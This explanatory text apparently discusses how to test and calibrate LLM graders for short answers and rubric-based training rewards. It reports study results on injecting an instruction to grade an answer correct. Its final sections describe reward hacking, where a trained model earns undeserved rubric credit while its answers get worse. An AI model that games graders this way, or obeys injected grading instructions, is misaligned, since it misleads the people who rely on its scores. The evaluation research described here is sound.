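A teacher can also damage a good answer and check whether the grade changes. In *RubricRobustness*, Sharma, Kenstler and Liu (2026) did this with chatbot responses from HealthBench and WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They reversed the meaning of statements, deleted parts of the response, or added irrelevant text. Both benchmarks use an LLM to score responses against a list of criteria.

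Reversed statements test whether the grader detects a contradiction, and the graders detected them reliably. Scores fell steeply as the damage increased, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Added text tests relevance, and the graders often missed it. It often took damage to more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by a quarter. Deletions test completeness, but the abstract and lay summary of *RubricRobustness* give no result for them.

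Graders may react weakly to irrelevant text because of the rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had an LLM classify HealthBench's criteria. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carry about 76% of the weight, and those that depend on avoiding errors or unwanted content carry only 22.5%. A grader that follows the rubric therefore has few grounds for taking marks off for padding.

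A grader may be right to ignore an irrelevant addition to a school answer. A student who makes both points about the spoons and adds a remark about soup still deserves "correct" under the 2013 definitions. Replacing the required points is a better test of relevance. The table shows four changes to the answer "They're the same temperature, but metal takes heat from your hand faster."

| Change | New answer | Label it should get | What it tests |
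|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a point | They're the same temperature, but metal takes heat from your hand more slowly. | Contradictory | Contradiction |
| Delete a point | Metal takes heat from your hand faster. | Partially correct | Completeness |
| Replace both points | Metal is shiny and wood isn't. | Irrelevant | Relevance |
| Add a remark | They're the same temperature, but metal takes heat from your hand faster. Wooden spoons are better for soup. | Correct | Whether padding lowers the grade |

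Nobody has to mark these answers, because the change determines the label. But they are more clear-cut than many real answers, so they can't replace the borderline answers in the main test.

An answer's label should stay the same after edits that keep its meaning. Deng and colleagues found that paraphrasing answers barely affected their grader's accuracy. Typos and scanning errors lowered it, and automatic synonym replacement lowered it most. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so that drop doesn't necessarily reflect a flaw in the grader.

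They also replaced answers with fixed text, such as "I don't know" or an instruction to grade the answer correct. The grader labelled over 90% of these as non-domain, contradictory or irrelevant. In one case it got wrong, it filled in the missing explanation from the reference answer and gave credit for the single word "solution".

Testing requires both kinds of change, because a grader can pass one test and fail the other. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the judges they tested scored 0.945 for ignoring changes that shouldn't matter, but only 0.319 for responding to changes that should.

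### Referring answers when the runs disagree

Some errors will survive any revision, so the system can refer doubtful answers to a person instead of grading every answer itself. Deng and colleagues ran their grader ten times on each SciEntsBank answer and kept the majority label only if enough runs agreed. They raised the required agreement from 55% to 95%, or from six runs to all ten.

| Labels | Required agreement | Share graded by the LLM | Accuracy on that share |
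|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 55% | 92.8% | 59.3% |
| Five | 95% | 54% | 64.1% |
| Two | 55% | 98.2% | 77.4% |
| Two | 95% | 85.6% | 81.1% |

With five labels, the stricter rule referred about 39 more answers in every 100 to human markers but raised accuracy on the rest by less than five points. Judging by the figures, the grader had labelled about 53% of those 39 correctly, so the markers would have found about 18 errors, compared with about 16 in 39 answers chosen at random. Even when all ten runs agreed, 36% of the labels were wrong according to the dataset.

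The vote was more useful with two labels. Only about 52% of the extra answers it referred were right, compared with 81% of those the grader kept.

Voting can also flag too few answers. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs give yes-or-no verdicts on science answers five times each. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, but about a quarter of the majority verdicts were wrong. Even if the majority had been wrong in every split vote, more than half of the wrong verdicts would have been unanimous.

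Asking the LLM to state its confidence took only one call, and the stated confidence matched its actual accuracy more closely. On SciEntsBank, the larger models could grade 31% of answers at 90% accuracy by keeping only those with high stated confidence. On long chemistry answers, the share was under 4%. The cut-off also has to suit the grader. Because 86% of the stated confidences and token probabilities were above 0.8, a cut-off of 0.5 would refer very few answers to people.

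### Adding information from similar answers

Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, combined the grader's own signals with a measure of how ambiguous the answer was. They used gpt-oss-20b to mark SciEntsBank answers as correct or incorrect. About 10% of the answers served as a calibration set with known human labels. The method had three steps:

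1. Collect three signals from the LLM: its stated confidence, the probability it gave its label, and how often it chose the same label in repeated runs.
2. Group the calibration answers by meaning and measure how mixed the human labels are in each group. A new answer gets the value of the nearest group.
3. Train a small classifier on these measures and the answer's length to estimate how likely the answer is to be correct.

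The LLM graded 70.4% of answers correctly without referral. When the researchers set aside the 40% with the lowest combined confidence, it graded about 90% of the rest correctly. None of the LLM's own signals did as well alone, and the combination was less accurate without the ambiguity measure.

These figures imply that the LLM had labelled only about 41% of the referred answers correctly. Because there were only two labels, reversing all of those grades would have been more accurate than keeping them. The classifier had therefore probably learned to recognise some of the LLM's regular mistakes as well as doubtful answers. A better rubric might correct some of those mistakes without referral. The results come from one LLM and one dataset, so the gain may differ with other LLMs or datasets.

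### Referral or another revision

Cong and colleagues distinguish uncertainty that comes from the answer from uncertainty that comes from the grader's limits. Improving the grader can't remove the first kind, so it is better to refer these answers to a person than to revise the grader again. If a student writes "It's the heat in your hand", no rule can establish whether the student meant that heat leaves the hand faster. A teacher might know from the rest of the student's work, or could ask the student.

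A new rule is better than referral when the same kind of answer keeps appearing and people agree on its label. If 40 students write "metal is a better conductor", one sentence in the rubric can settle all 40 cases, and it can be reused next year with no extra work. Referral takes marking time every year. At the 40% referral rate in the study by Cong and colleagues, a person would have to mark 400 of every 1,000 answers.

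Rare cases are better referred to a person than covered by a new rule. A rule for an answer that appears five times a year might cause errors in other grades, and the teacher would never collect the 150 or so answers needed to test it. Referral is also safer when recent revisions have only moved errors from one side of the boundary to the other. If two teachers disagree about what deserves credit, referral keeps the LLM from settling the question by default, but the teachers should eventually agree on a rule.

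The referred answers can show when another revision is due. If people keep changing "correct" to "partially correct" for the same reason, the rubric probably lacks a rule. *CHiL(L)Grader* (2026) also uses people's corrections to keep training the grader itself. But referred answers are not a fair sample, since answers that the LLM grades confidently and wrongly never reach a person. People should also mark a random sample of the answers that the LLM graded alone.

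### Checking a grader used for training

A grader that passes all these tests can become unreliable when its scores are used to train another model, as in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The model produces several answers to each prompt, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader gives some answers undeserved credit, the model learns to produce more answers like them. The grader's error rate can then rise even though the grader hasn't changed, because it is now grading different answers.

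Mahmoud and colleagues measured this while training Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. On the untrained model's answers, the training grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of three stronger LLMs on 83% of criteria. Every 25 steps during training, the researchers checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited. All three stronger LLMs rejected 39% of these at the first check and 65% by the end. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

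Many of the errors looked like confusion between "partially correct" and "correct". Across the four main training runs, 36% of the undeserved credits were for meeting only part of a criterion. Another 35% were for something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and 29% were for covering the topic without making the required point.

A stronger training grader, GPT-OSS-120B, kept the share of undeserved new credits between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But answers could still get worse while scoring well on the rubric. The three stronger LLMs preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% when they judged without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less relevant, and about 90% of the weight in a sample of the training rubrics rewarded including something.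 Expert marks would be stronger evidence, since all these judges were LLMs, but the result suggests that some of the renewed checks should be done without the training rubric.

These checks need to happen during training as well as at the end. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) regraded a model's medical answers every 20 steps with an LLM that cost about 20 times as much as the training grader. The training grader's score kept rising and reached 72%, but the stronger grader's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then fell, so checking only the final model would have missed the better version. Leaving out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step generally reduced the later decline but didn't prevent it.
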